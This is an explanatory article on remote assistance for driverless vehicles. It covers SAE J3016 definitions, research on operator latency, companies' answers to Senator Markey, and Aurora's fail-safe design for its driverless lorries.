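# Remote assistance for driverless vehicles: fail-safe design, limits on operator tools and time-limited commands

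## What remote assistance is and how it differs from remote driving

Remote assistance is help that a distant person gives a driverless vehicle while the vehicle's own system keeps driving. When the vehicle meets a situation its software cannot resolve, such as unannounced roadworks or an object in its lane that it cannot identify, it sends a request with camera images to a remote operator. The operator looks at the images and replies, and the vehicle continues its trip. In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time.

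If the radio link to a remotely driven vehicle breaks, the vehicle loses its driver. With remote assistance, software on board drives the vehicle, so it can wait or park until the operator answers. The industry's claim that its operators merely advise is persuasive largely because of this difference. But the difference protects people only if engineers have built the vehicle so that a late, missing or wrong answer does little harm.

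### The driving task and the safe stop

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard that the engineering society SAE International writes with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its April 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that can together perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. That task has six parts: steering; braking and accelerating; watching the road, which includes recognising objects and preparing a response to them; carrying out the response; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It does not include choosing a destination or departure time. People disagree about whether someone who shows a vehicle the way round an obstacle is already driving, partly because the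 task includes planning manoeuvres.

J3016 divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 and uses the term automated driving system (ADS) for Level 3 and above. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over when the system issues a request. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis and lorries, the system needs no such person within its operational design domain, the places, weather and traffic it is designed for. If something breaks or the vehicle leaves that domain, a Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

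A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not specify where the vehicle must stop, so it may halt in its own lane, pull out of traffic first, or drive back to its depot. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 vehicle in a city centre has a system failure, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for help.

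The driving that leads to such a stop is called the minimal risk manoeuvre, a name that can mislead. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings may cause a collision on the way, even if it ends up safely stationary. Several of the same researchers, who work at the Technical University of Braunschweig and the remote-driving company Vay, had earlier simulated a vehicle that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied how hard the vehicle braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and found that, under their assumptions, straight-line braking could count as unsafe.

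### Two clauses of J3016

Clause 3.23 of the 2021 edition defines remote assistance as information or advice that a remote human gives, in response to an event, to a vehicle in driverless operation. It is meant to let the trip continue "when the ADS encounters a situation it cannot manage". The operator may give the ADS revised goals or tasks, but the ADS performs the complete driving task throughout, including any fallback to a safe stop. Clause 3.24 defines remote driving as a remote driver performing some or all of the driving task, or the fallback, in real time. The remote driver has authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed.

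In SAE International's interview *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee responsible for the standard, illustrated the difference with a driverless car that comes up behind a double-parked vehicle. To pass, the car would have to cross a double yellow line into the oncoming lane, so it signals a person in the fleet's operations centre. That person is driving remotely if they watch through the car's cameras and work its steering and brakes with a joystick, but giving remote assistance if they send an instruction and the car carries out the pass on its own.

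Wendling added that the first car would be Level 3 and the second Level 4. The standard is less strict and allows a Level 4 vehicle to accept a remote driver. One of its examples is a campus delivery vehicle that parks itself at the roadside after a failure, after which a remote driver brings it back to its yard. The level depends on whether the vehicle needs a human to reach safety. The presence or absence of a joystick in the operations centre therefore does not show whether a company's claim to Level 4 is true.

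The standard also limits who counts as a remote driver. A police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that traffic should ignore a stop sign does not become the remote driver of every automated vehicle in earshot, and a motorist who flashes headlamps to encourage another vehicle to overtake does not become its remote driver. Both create conditions to which the ADS responds. A similar argument holds that remote advice is not driving, because the operator's answer is one more input and the ADS determines how the vehicle moves.

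How much the ADS decides depends on the design. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) sorts research systems by which part of the vehicle's software the human replaces. In trajectory guidance, which the survey classes as remote driving, the operator supplies a path with a speed for each stretch, and the vehicle follows it strictly. In waypoint guidance, which it classes as remote assistance, the operator clicks points on a camera image or a map. The vehicle's own planner then tries to follow the resulting path but may deviate from it to account for what the sensors perceive. An operator could use a mouse and keyboard for either, so the two might look the same in the control room. The difference is whether the vehicle replans the path itself, which only someone with access to the software can verify.

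Other bodies define the boundary slightly differently. BSI (2023), the British standards organisation, excludes both the driving task and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. By that definition, an operator who could only trigger an emergency stop would be doing more than assisting, whereas Majstorović and colleagues class that power as remote monitoring. ISO (2025), in a standard for low-speed Level 4 vehicles on predefined routes, uses "remote support" for a combination of monitoring, assistance and, under very limited conditions, driving. Some writers use "teleoperation" to mean remote driving and others use it for everything that a distant person does, so J3016 avoids the word.

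### From the joystick to advice

Research on remotely operated road vehicles began with remote driving. In 1997 Bensoussan and Parent presented a vehicle that an operator drove by joystick, using a camera image and ultrasound readings. Majstorović and colleagues report that even this limited system exposed transmission delay and the operator's poor awareness of the vehicle's surroundings, two problems that researchers have worked on ever since. In 2013 Gnatzig and colleagues introduced and tested a general system design that combined video streams with a map of occupied space from laser sensors.

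Some researchers dealt with delay by shifting work from the operator to the vehicle. In another of Gnatzig's designs, the operator laid down short pieces of path, each several metres long. The vehicle drove along each piece and stopped at its end unless the operator had added the next one. Hoffmann and colleagues turned each input from the steering wheel and pedals into a planned movement that ends at a standstill. In both designs, the vehicle stops if the operator sends no further commands. The time-limited commands of later systems rest on the same principle, but they expire after a set time rather than a set distance.

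Other designs left even more to the software. Hosseini and colleagues had the vehicle compute many possible paths, group similar ones and offer the operator one path from each group. Feiler and Diermeyer limited the operator to correcting the vehicle's perception. The operator outlines an object that is holding up the vehicle, and the vehicle then treats the outlined area as free space or as an obstacle.

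When SAE International's editors interviewed Wendling in 2021, they suggested that remote assistance and remote driving were still somewhat beyond current industry practice. She replied that companies with driverless vehicles in cities particularly needed the distinction between the two, and that it had been one of the hardest issues before the joint committee. Brettin and colleagues have since cited the robotaxi companies Zoox and Waymo's public descriptions of their own systems. They observe that in most such descriptions, an ADS or something like it stays active while the operator supports it with waypoints or other inputs from a mouse and keyboard.

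In November 2023 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme under SAE, issued a best practice on when and how vehicles should use remote assistance (AVSC, 2023). On 25 August 2026 it announced a second one on how companies should train, qualify and assess remote operators, with advice on interface design and operators' well-being (AVSC, 2026). Both are voluntary. SAE International published a revision of J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), on 20 September 2026. Its short description of Level 4 is automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk".

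### One request, step by step

The 2023 best practice divides an episode of remote assistance into three stages, which are collecting data from the vehicle, triggering a request, and responding to it. The example of the double-parked lorry illustrates these stages and what the vehicle must do afterwards.

A driverless car detects a stationary lorry in its lane but cannot determine whether it is queuing or parked. The car's planner finds no route past without crossing the double yellow line. This situation triggers remote assistance, but the car slows and stops behind the lorry before anyone has answered. AVSC describes the stop as part of the design: when circumstances exceed what the ADS can handle, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, and the vehicle can then request assistance.

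Remote assistance depends on the car recognising that it needs help. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told AutoVision News in *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent requests might be a financial problem for a company but are not necessarily a safety problem. He was worried about a vehicle that fails to ask for help when it should and keeps driving while confused. Safeguards on the operator's answer don't help in that case, because the operator is never asked.

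The car sends images and other sensor data with its request. The operator sees a driver unloading parcels, concludes that the lorry will stay where it is, and replies that the car may cross the line to pass. Often the vehicle needs permission more than it needs help perceiving the scene. AVSC's director, Darcyne Foldenauer, gives the example of temporary markings that lead traffic onto a road shoulder at a construction site. The ADS has read the markings, but it requests confirmation before doing something the rules of the road normally forbid.

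The car now compares the reply with what its sensors currently detect. If the oncoming lane is clear, it pulls out. If a cyclist is approaching, it waits for the cyclist to pass. If the lorry has begun to move, the reply no longer fits the scene and the car should refuse it. The car keeps doing all the driving during the pass, so if a pedestrian steps out from behind the lorry, it brakes without consulting anyone. The operator has no duty to spot the pedestrian. In Koopman's reading of the 2023 practice, the vehicle "retains full responsibility for safe operation".

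### Four failures and the safeguard against each

Even a well-timed request for assistance may go unanswered because the link drops or every operator is busy. The safeguard is a vehicle that can reach a safe state on its own and stay in it until someone replies. Brettin and colleagues explain why designers cannot assume that a vehicle will be able to do this. Suppose a vehicle asks for guidance through a construction site because the site lies outside its operational design domain, and the connection degrades halfway through. Its ADS may be unable to perform a proper minimal risk manoeuvre there. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can still carry out such a manoeuvre, using a system dedicated to that purpose.

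An answer may also be unsafe, as when the operator overlooks the cyclist. To guard against this, the vehicle has a right to reject, which lets it refuse, delay or adjust guidance that its own sensing shows to be unsafe. This protection is limited because the vehicle asks for help in situations that it cannot resolve itself. J3016 gives the example of a vehicle that stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote operator identifies the object as an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. If the vehicle rejected every answer that contradicted its perception, it would never pass the bag, but if it accepted the answer and the operator was mistaken, it would drive into something solid. Remote assistance can therefore affect safety more than its classification suggests.

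Excessive operator authority is a flaw in the system even before anyone makes a mistake. An operator who can steer, set the speed or switch off collision avoidance can do far more damage, by error or malice, than one who can only approve a proposed path. Restricted tools address this by limiting which commands the operator can send. For the car behind the lorry, the interface might let the operator permit it to cross the line but not control its speed.

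The remaining failure is a stale answer. The operator approves the pass because images show an empty oncoming lane, but the lane fills before the approval reaches the car. A time-limited command is guidance that the vehicle may act on only until a stated time, after which it must stop or ask again. The right time limit depends on how long messages take to arrive and how long the operator takes to decide.

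## Latency: what delay does to remote driving and to remote advice

Engineers can measure both times, but companies, researchers and politicians measure different parts of the exchange and call all of them latency. A figure in milliseconds is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which events marked the start and end of the measurement.

### Where the time goes

When a car stops at roadworks and sends video to an operator, its camera first has to capture the scene. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) used 20 frames a second, a rate at which up to 50 milliseconds (ms) can pass before an event appears in a frame. The car then compresses the video, because a 4G mobile link carries only about 3 to 8 megabits a second on average. The video travels over the mobile network to the operations centre (the uplink), where a computer decodes and displays it.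 The operator looks, thinks and clicks. The click travels back (the downlink), and the car's software checks it, plans a movement and turns the wheels.

Of the seven parts of the delay (capture, encoding, uplink, display, decision, downlink and execution), only the uplink and downlink belong to the network, and they are not always the slowest. Trautmannsheimer and her colleagues at the Technical University of Munich cite a test of the university's teleoperation software by Kerbl and colleagues. Switching from a cable to 4G added a median of 36 ms, while the whole path from camera to screen took 150 to 200 ms, so most of the delay came from handling the video. Radio links can be much slower. The same paper cites an average of 82 ms from urban driving tests in the United States, and a 2025 OECD report with American values of up to 358 ms.

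A vehicle also takes time to carry out a command. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compares an operator's steering inputs with the vehicle's actual response over about 250 seconds of driving. The combined delay from the network and the steering system was usually small but sometimes reached 750 ms. The researchers considered their system safe at low speed (less than 20 km/h).

Latency, strictly, is the time a message takes to travel between vehicle and operator, in one direction or both. Response time is the time from the vehicle's request to the arrival of the answer, so it includes any wait for a free operator and the operator's thinking. The age of the evidence is the time since the camera recorded the image the operator relied on. Even with a latency of 150 ms, an answer may take ten seconds because every operator was busy. That answer may rest on an image one second old, if the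 operator was watching live video, or ten seconds old, if the operator was looking at a still picture sent with the request.

Public debate confuses network latency with response time. When the US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026, he asked for their average and worst-case latency. He described this as the time from a vehicle's request until a human begins to deal with it, and the time from the human's input until the vehicle acts. Together these make up the response time, apart from the operator's thinking. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied without a figure. Waymo, in a letter of the same date, gave its network latency and pointed out that assigning, reviewing and answering a request takes additional time. It wrote that the whole exchange lasts "a matter of seconds" on average. None of the seven companies gave a worst case for the whole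 exchange.

### Experiments with remote drivers

The most commonly cited latency is 300 ms. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wrote in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, its report on the companies' answers, that research suggests a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. The report's source is a driving-simulator study that Stefan Neumeier and colleagues presented in 2019. Neumeier's doctoral thesis, *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (2023), describes the experiment in detail.

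Twenty-eight licensed drivers sat at a steering wheel and pedals in front of three monitors. Each drove a slalom between pylons, a road with bends and a parking manoeuvre, doing all three tasks with added delays of 0, 150 and 300 ms. The simulator applied the delay to both the picture and the driver's commands, so the added round-trip delays were 0, 300 and 600 ms. The equipment contributed another 67 ms.

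On the slalom, the median driver's average speed fell from 20 km/h without added delay to 18 km/h and then to 15 km/h. Drivers turned the wheel further with each increase in delay, and with the longest delay they left the lane significantly more often. On the bends, Neumeier judged that they drove similarly with a 300 ms round trip and without added delay, but the 600 ms round trip slowed them from 38 to 31 km/h. The delays made no significant difference to parking, which drivers did at about 4 km/h. Drivers' median rating of their own workload rose from 4.5 without added delay to 7.5 and then 13.

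Neumeier concluded that a round trip below 300 ms is short enough for skilled and trained operators, but called the results first tendencies. The study measured lane position, steering, speed, braking and workload but reported no crash rate, so "dangerous" is an inference by Markey's office. That inference is reasonable for a slalom, where Neumeier thought even the shorter delay could be too long for safe driving, but it does not hold for parking.

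Neumeier's 300 ms limit for remote driving is a round trip, which corresponds to 150 ms each way. Markey's office cites the 300 ms shortly before it lists the companies' one-way figures, so a reader will naturally compare the two and think the limit is twice as high as it is.

Newer work does not show a clear threshold either. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested 25 people, recruited mainly around a university, on a simulated route with hazards such as a rolling box, a construction site and pedestrians getting off a bus. They added 100 or 300 ms of delay, combined each with better or worse video, and compared these four conditions with a best case. Before adding any delay, they measured 413 ms between a driver's steering input and the visible result on the screen. Nobody therefore drove with a short delay, which may have made the effect of the added delay harder to detect.

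Drivers corrected their steering more often with 300 ms of added delay than with 100 ms. Average speed and the number of crashes did not differ significantly between those conditions. The estimate was 2.3 times as many crashes at the longer delay, but the data were compatible with anything from 0.7 to 7.6 times as many, and there were too few crashes to confirm a danger or rule one out. Video quality matters to any limit on delay. With the better video, drivers at the longer delay stayed within 2 km/h of their best-case speed on average, but the researchers could not establish this with the worse video. Heart rate also rose with delay, by about 12 beats a minute, which the researchers took as a sign of strain that questionnaires miss. That finding needs checking, because they report longer gaps between heartbeats in their table but describe the gaps as shorter in the text, for the same condition.

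*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports a similar threshold for people operating a mobile robot. They first drove significantly slower and steered significantly less accurately at delays between 200 and 300 ms. Because a robot isn't a car in traffic, this supports the general range but not a legal limit for road vehicles.

### Varying delay and lost connections

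Each of these experiments held delay constant for a stretch of driving, but delay on mobile networks varies. Neumeier measured German networks from moving cars, and on one set of test drives the median latency was only about 31 ms. He still concluded that the network varied too much for remote driving to be available at all times. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), a study of camera-based lane keeping, cites similar evidence from commercial 5G. In that work, Alsolami and colleagues drew attention to variation among the slowest messages, which can affect a remote driver even when the median latency is low.

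Researchers have not settled whether varying delay is worse for a driver than constant delay. Neumeier's participants also drove a longer road on which the delay changed from section to section, between zero and 250 ms each way. They rated the workload at 10, between their ratings for the two constant delays. Kang and colleagues had earlier found constant delay easier to drive with, but Neumeier could not confirm this. His comparison was weak because the road with varying delay had a different layout. His thesis is also inconsistent about how steadily participants kept their lane under varying delay. In one passage, their steadiness differs significantly only from driving without delay, and in another only from driving with the shorter constant delay.

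A lost connection is the extreme case of delay. Brettin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to guarantee a link reliable enough to base a safety argument on. They also point out a gap in J3016, which does not treat the loss of the link to a remote driver as a failure that obliges the automated driving system to reach a minimal risk condition. The standard leaves this case to a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in the lane, and places such strategies outside its scope. Brettin and colleagues propose tying remote operation to the vehicle's ability to stop safely by itself, so that the safety argument rests on the vehicle rather than the network.

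### The companies' figures

Five of the seven companies gave Markey's office some figure for latency in February and March 2026, in their letters or in later correspondence with their staff.

| Company | Latency | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms (US centres); 250 ms (abroad) | Median, one-way | Letter |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; 500 ms | Usual range, one-way; worst case | Letter for the range, correspondence for both |
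| Motional | 300 ms to the operator; 80 ms back | One-way, by direction | Correspondence |
| Nuro | 200 ms | One-way | Correspondence; the letter has "a few hundred milliseconds" |
| Zoox | 333 ms | Worst case | Correspondence |
| Aurora | None | | |
| Tesla | None | | |

The table can't be used to rank the companies. Half of Waymo's messages take longer than its median, which doesn't show how much longer. May Mobility's 500 ms worst case is far above its usual range, so typical and worst-case delays can differ widely within one company. Markey's office also didn't record what counts as a worst case, which could be the slowest message ever, the slowest in a thousand, or a design limit.

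The companies may also be measuring different intervals. Waymo's letter describes latency as the time it takes to send a piece of information between agent and vehicle. Nuro's letter uses the term "total delay", which could include the time spent compressing and displaying the video. If it does, Nuro would report a higher number than Waymo on an identical network.

Doubling a one-way delay can give the wrong round-trip time, because the two directions can differ. Messages from Motional's vehicles take 300 ms to reach the operator, while replies take 80 ms to return, presumably because video is much bulkier than a short command. The round trip is 380 ms, but doubling one direction would give either 600 ms or 160 ms. Markey's office adds that Motional typically operates with a human supervising inside the vehicle, so a slow answer carries less risk there than in an empty car. All the figures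 come from the companies themselves.

Markey's office paid particular attention to Waymo's operators in the Philippines. Waymo had argued that physical distance matters much less than network distance, since its American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. The office replied that Waymo's own numbers undermine this claim, because they show latency two-thirds higher abroad. Waymo's American comparison doesn't explain the overseas gap. But the gap is 100 ms each way, and how much it matters depends on what else happens between the question and the answer.

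### From milliseconds to metres

In half a second, May Mobility's worst-case delay, a car at 25 mph travels about 5.6 metres and a lorry at 65 mph about 14.5 metres. A remote driver has to steer and brake based on a position the vehicle has already passed by that distance. Neumeier therefore designed an algorithm that recommends lower speeds as latency rises, taking account of braking distance, curves and the gap to the vehicle ahead.

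When an operator gives advice, thinking time adds far more delay than the network does. Suppose a Waymo operator in the Philippines looks at an image, considers it for 4 seconds and replies. The image takes 0.25 seconds to arrive and the reply takes 0.25 seconds to return, so the evidence is 4.5 seconds old when the car receives the answer. With an operator in Arizona it would be 4.3 seconds old, a reduction of less than 5 per cent. One extra second of hesitation would add five times the delay that the move to Arizona removes. These figures exclude any time the request spends in a queue.

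In 4.5 seconds, a car travels about 50 metres at 25 mph and about 131 metres at 65 mph. A pedestrian walking at a normal pace covers about 6 metres, enough to get from the pavement to the far side of a traffic lane. Often, other people move during the delay while the vehicle waits. Motional wrote that its vehicles usually stand still or move very slowly during a request. Waymo's cars, however, may also ask for advice when they could confidently proceed without it, and a car that keeps moving may have left the place shown to the remote adviser before the reply arrives.

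Live video lets the operator see the scene change while thinking, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. An operator who checks the oncoming lane and then the roadworks will click based on a view of the lane that is already a few seconds old.

### Whether advice needs a latency limit

According to Markey's office, no research and no federal standard has identified the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous, and each company has in effect set its own threshold. The experiments described above support this, since they all tested the effect of delay on steering a vehicle or robot, and none tested advice to a vehicle that drives itself. Several companies told the office that their vehicles stop or pull over when they cannot reach an operator in time. The office argues that this shows the vehicles depend on timely help, and notes that the safeguard assumes a vehicle can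 get off the road without help.

The companies reply that a self-driving vehicle is much less sensitive to delay. Waymo wrote that it has never used remote driving, which it called "far more sensitive to latency". Zoox wrote that its operators do not have to respond in real time to avoid a collision, because the vehicle can drive and pull over without a connection. If an operator is seeing an outdated picture, Zoox added, the vehicle "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality".

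This is a good reply for collision avoidance. The vehicle brakes using its own sensors, so a delay of 250 ms or 4 seconds at the operations centre does not change when it brakes. A vehicle that stops because no answer arrives does depend on an operator to continue the trip, as the companies admit, but that dependence is a safety problem only where the stop itself is hazardous.

The reply fits Tesla less well. Tesla told Markey that, as a last resort, its operators may take direct control at up to 10 mph, so the research on remote driving applies in those cases. The 10 mph limit, about 16 km/h, is below the 20 km/h that the 5G researchers accepted. But it is about as fast as Neumeier's participants drove the slalom, where delay did affect them, and four times as fast as they parked. Tesla wrote that it verifies connection quality before the vehicle accepts any command, but it gave no latency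 figure or limit.

Zoox's assurance holds only for conflicts that the vehicle can detect, so it also does not cover answers about a scene that has since changed in a way the vehicle cannot recognise. Suppose a car stops at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic, and asks for help because it cannot interpret the officer's gestures. The operator sees the officer wave the car through and approves. The approval reaches the car four seconds later, when the officer has already turned to let the crossing traffic go. The junction ahead may still be empty for a moment, in which case the collision-avoidance software detects no hazard. To recognise that the approval is out of date, the car would have to interpret the officer's gestures, which it could not do when it asked for help.

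A ceiling on network latency would do little for that car, since at Waymo's overseas latency figures even an instantaneous link would have made the evidence only half a second fresher. It would be better to limit how old the evidence can be when the vehicle acts, and that limit would have to vary with the question. An operator's judgement that a lorry is parked may stay good for several minutes, but a judgement about a gap in traffic or an officer's signal may be out of date within a second or two. Designers can enforce such a limit by making the operator's permission expire, provided they count from when the camera recorded the scene rather than from when the operator clicked.

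## Aurora's trucks: a vehicle that must be safe when nobody answers

When a permission expires, the vehicle still needs help, and whether the delay can hurt anyone depends on what the vehicle does next. Aurora, whose driverless lorries haul freight in the south-western United States, requires them to stay safe even when no answer comes. In its letter to Senator Markey of 17 February 2026, Aurora wrote that if a remote operator does not respond to a request, "for whatever reason, the safety of the truck should not be affected". The lorry would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

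Engineers call a system fail-safe if losing a part or a signal leaves it in a safe state. Railway air brakes are a textbook case, because pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train. For remote assistance, this means that outside help may improve the service, but safety must not depend on it. This is harder for a lorry than for a train, because a lorry that brakes from 65 mph to a halt in its lane is a hazard. If nobody answers its request for help, the lorry has to keep driving well enough to get out of the traffic.

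### Why Aurora ruled out remote driving

Aurora's *Teleassist* (2019), written when all the company's vehicles carried safety drivers, explains the reasoning behind the design. Aurora treated safety and reliability as separate goals. Safety was a condition for deployment, and trained people would stay behind the wheel until the company was confident that its ADS drove more safely than the average human. Reliability meant the quality of the service after that, particularly availability, the time for which vehicles can do their job. Remote operators support reliability by helping cautious vehicles that sometimes get stuck, whereas safety drivers are there to prevent crashes.

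Aurora gave three reasons for not letting the remote operator drive:

- **Delay.** Remote driving needs low latency, which is hard to achieve and even harder to maintain, since gaps in coverage and busy periods slow or interrupt the connection.
- **A poor view of the scene.** Blind spots, low resolution and lens distortion hide things from the operator, who also cannot feel the vehicle move and so struggles to judge how far to turn the wheel or press a pedal.
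- **Lapses of attention.** People find it hard to stay alert over long distances. Aurora was building an ADS partly to remove that weakness and saw no sense in bringing it back at a remote desk.

Better networks and cameras could weaken the first two reasons, but not the one about attention. That reason also applies to advisers, though less strongly, because an adviser whose mind wanders may answer late or wrongly but is not responsible for braking the truck. Aurora's operators work 12-hour day or night shifts, and the company told Markey that it gives them fatigue training and limits the use of personal devices in their workspace.

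The design that followed gives operators no access to steering, brakes or throttle. A software interface turns the ADS's internal data into a readable question, such as "Should I go around this vehicle?", and turns the operator's reply back into data. The motion planner, which chooses the vehicle's movements, already compares options such as waiting and going around. It takes the reply into account and checks whether it can follow the guidance safely. Aurora claimed only that this design reduces sensitivity to the three problems. Operators still rely on cameras that may have blind spots.

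In Aurora's example, a traffic guard waves vehicles towards an unexpected detour. The ADS fails to interpret the gesture, so the vehicle stops at the junction and waits. After a while the system alerts the operations centre that the vehicle has stopped mid-route. An operator sees the guard on the live camera feed and tells the vehicle to take the other street, which it does when the way is clear. If nobody replies, the vehicle stays at the junction, which Aurora counted as a service failure rather than a safety failure.

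This was a plan in 2019, but by 2026 Aurora was describing a working system with the same limits, in which the ADS acts on a suggestion "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely". For instance, an operator can ask a lorry to pull onto the shoulder, but the vehicle chooses where to stop (Aurora, 2025).

### A request without a reply, on a motorway

Aurora has described most of the steps a lorry would take if nobody answered its request for guidance, though some of them appear in accounts of technical faults. Suppose a lorry is travelling at 65 mph and police vehicles have blocked the road ahead after a crash. Aurora lists accident scenes and blocked lanes among the situations in which its lorries request guidance.

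According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the lorry's long-range lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, can detect and track objects more than 450 metres away. At 65 mph, the lorry covers 450 metres in about 15.5 seconds. It has less time than that to respond, because the software must first work out that the objects mean the road is closed.

To request assistance, the truck sends a trigger to Aurora's Command Center, which is staffed whenever trucks are on the road. An operator there can open the truck's sensor feeds.

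**Waiting limit.** Neither the letter nor the safety report states how long a lorry waits for an answer, but the road sets a ceiling. If the lorry travels at speed *v*, can brake at a rate *a*, and must stop within a distance *D*, the longest it can keep its speed while waiting is

*t* = (*D* − *v*²/2*a*) / *v*

If the lorry brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 211 metres to stop from 65 mph (29 metres per second). It can therefore wait about 8 seconds before braking if it recognises the closure from 450 metres away, or 3 seconds from 300 metres. At 75 mph, the top speed Aurora allows, it can wait only 5 seconds from 450 metres.

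The exchange worked through earlier took four and a half seconds, with no time spent in a queue. That would sometimes be short enough and sometimes not, so a careful design would start slowing the lorry before anyone knows whether an answer is coming. Aurora's procedure for technical faults goes further. In Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2023), the ADS contacts an operator while it responds to the fault itself, so it doesn't need to wait for a reply before pulling over.

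Aurora has been less definite about requests that do not involve a fault. When a lorry meets conditions outside its operational design domain, according to the 2025 safety report, the trigger "will often correspond with a vehicle action to achieve a minimal risk condition". The word "often" means the lorry may keep driving during some requests, and the waiting limit matters for those.

**Choice of stopping place.** Aurora says that a lorry with a fault drives, if possible, to a "preferred pullover" on a frontage road alongside the motorway. There it is less likely to be hit, gets in the way less and is easier for a crew to reach. In most other cases it uses the shoulder, though some faults require an immediate stop. The letter's phrase about pulling off the freeway suggests a similar order of preference for unanswered requests. In the example, the lorry may already have passed the last exit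 before the crash. Aurora's preference for avoiding the shoulder of a busy motorway implies that a stopped lorry is not automatically safe, a problem discussed in a later section.

When the lorry has to stop, it turns on its hazard lights, pulls over and stays put, while flashing amber lights on the cab warn approaching traffic. If the fault clears before the lorry reaches its stopping place, it continues on its route. Once it has stopped, an operator can clear it to return to its route. In the 2023 account, the operator confirms that the lorry has stopped safely, reviews the fault and, if possible, fixes it remotely. The ADS then checks its own systems and looks for a gap in the traffic, which can take a long time for a 70-foot, 80,000-pound vehicle. If the remote repair fails, Aurora sends a crew.

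After a fault, the lorry can stop without anyone's permission but needs an operator's clearance to set off again. This is right for a fail-safe system, because the lorry stays parked if nobody answers. But it does not fit well with Aurora's statement to Markey that its operators are "limited to providing information or advice". Someone who repairs a fault and clears a lorry to rejoin a motorway is doing more than advising, even though they are not driving it.

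### Getting off the road with something broken

A lorry can pull over only if enough of it still works. Aurora's fault management system keeps a checklist on the sensors, computer and software, each of which continually reports its condition. When a check fails, the system assesses the severity of the fault and the state of the rest of the vehicle, then selects a response that engineers have defined in advance. If a tyre bursts, for example, the system identifies the damaged tyre, checks the other systems and pulls the lorry over when it is safe. If dirt blocks a sensor, the lorry first tries to clean it with compressed air and washer fluid. Aurora tests the system by creating faults artificially.

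The backup hardware covers steering, braking, power, energy storage, communication, computing and motion control. Without it, a lorry whose steering motor failed would need to leave the road but be unable to steer off it. Sterling Anderson, an Aurora co-founder, told Autonomous Vehicle International that fault management prepares the way for operating without safety drivers, chase vehicles or "remote human fallback systems".

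Backups help to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose a steering unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a trip. If two units fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million. If 1 per cent of failures have a cause that disables both units, such as a shared software bug, the chance is about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher. Aurora's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, an earlier safety report, claimed that the company's ADS could fail completely only if two independent failures happened at roughly the same time. This claim leaves out failures with a shared cause. The 2025 report is more careful, saying that the risk of both failing together for the same reason is very small, but it gives no figure.

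### Where the fail-safe claims sit

Aurora organises its safety argument as a safety case, a structured set of claims and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five principles sit below it: proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. In Aurora's online framework, the fail-safe claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe "in presence of faults and failures".

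In a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Aurora's chief safety officer, Nat Beuse, counted 460 claims, with 45 in the fail-safe branch and 239 in the proficient branch (Beuse, 2024, *Autonomous Vehicles*). Most of the claims therefore concern ordinary driving, though the counts do not measure how much weight each claim carries.

*Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) explains that when a safety driver is on board, Aurora needs claims about hiring and training that person. When nobody is on board, Aurora drops those claims and adds others, including one that the ADS can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre after detecting a fault. That claim concerns faults, which Aurora treats separately from unusual situations. Its *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) places fault detection, fault response and notifications under "fail-safe". It places unusual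 situations, or "corner cases", under "proficient", including those that arise when all the equipment is working. A lorry that misunderstands the road therefore falls mainly under "proficient", and its fail-safe response may never start.

### The lorry that does not ask

The no-reply requirement protects people only after a lorry has sent a request, so it doesn't help with the confused vehicle Koopman describes, which never sends one. Under the AVSC practice that Aurora follows, operators aren't responsible for catching such a vehicle either. AutoVision News wrote that they "are not supposed to notice something dangerous and intervene".

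Health checks are unreliable here, because the ADS can be wrong about what is in front of the lorry even when the cameras are clean and the computer works. Aurora therefore uses the ISO 26262 standard for equipment that fails and a separate standard, ISO 21448, for equipment that works as designed but meets a situation it cannot handle. For the second kind of danger, Aurora sorts situations by whether its engineers know about them and whether the ADS can handle them.

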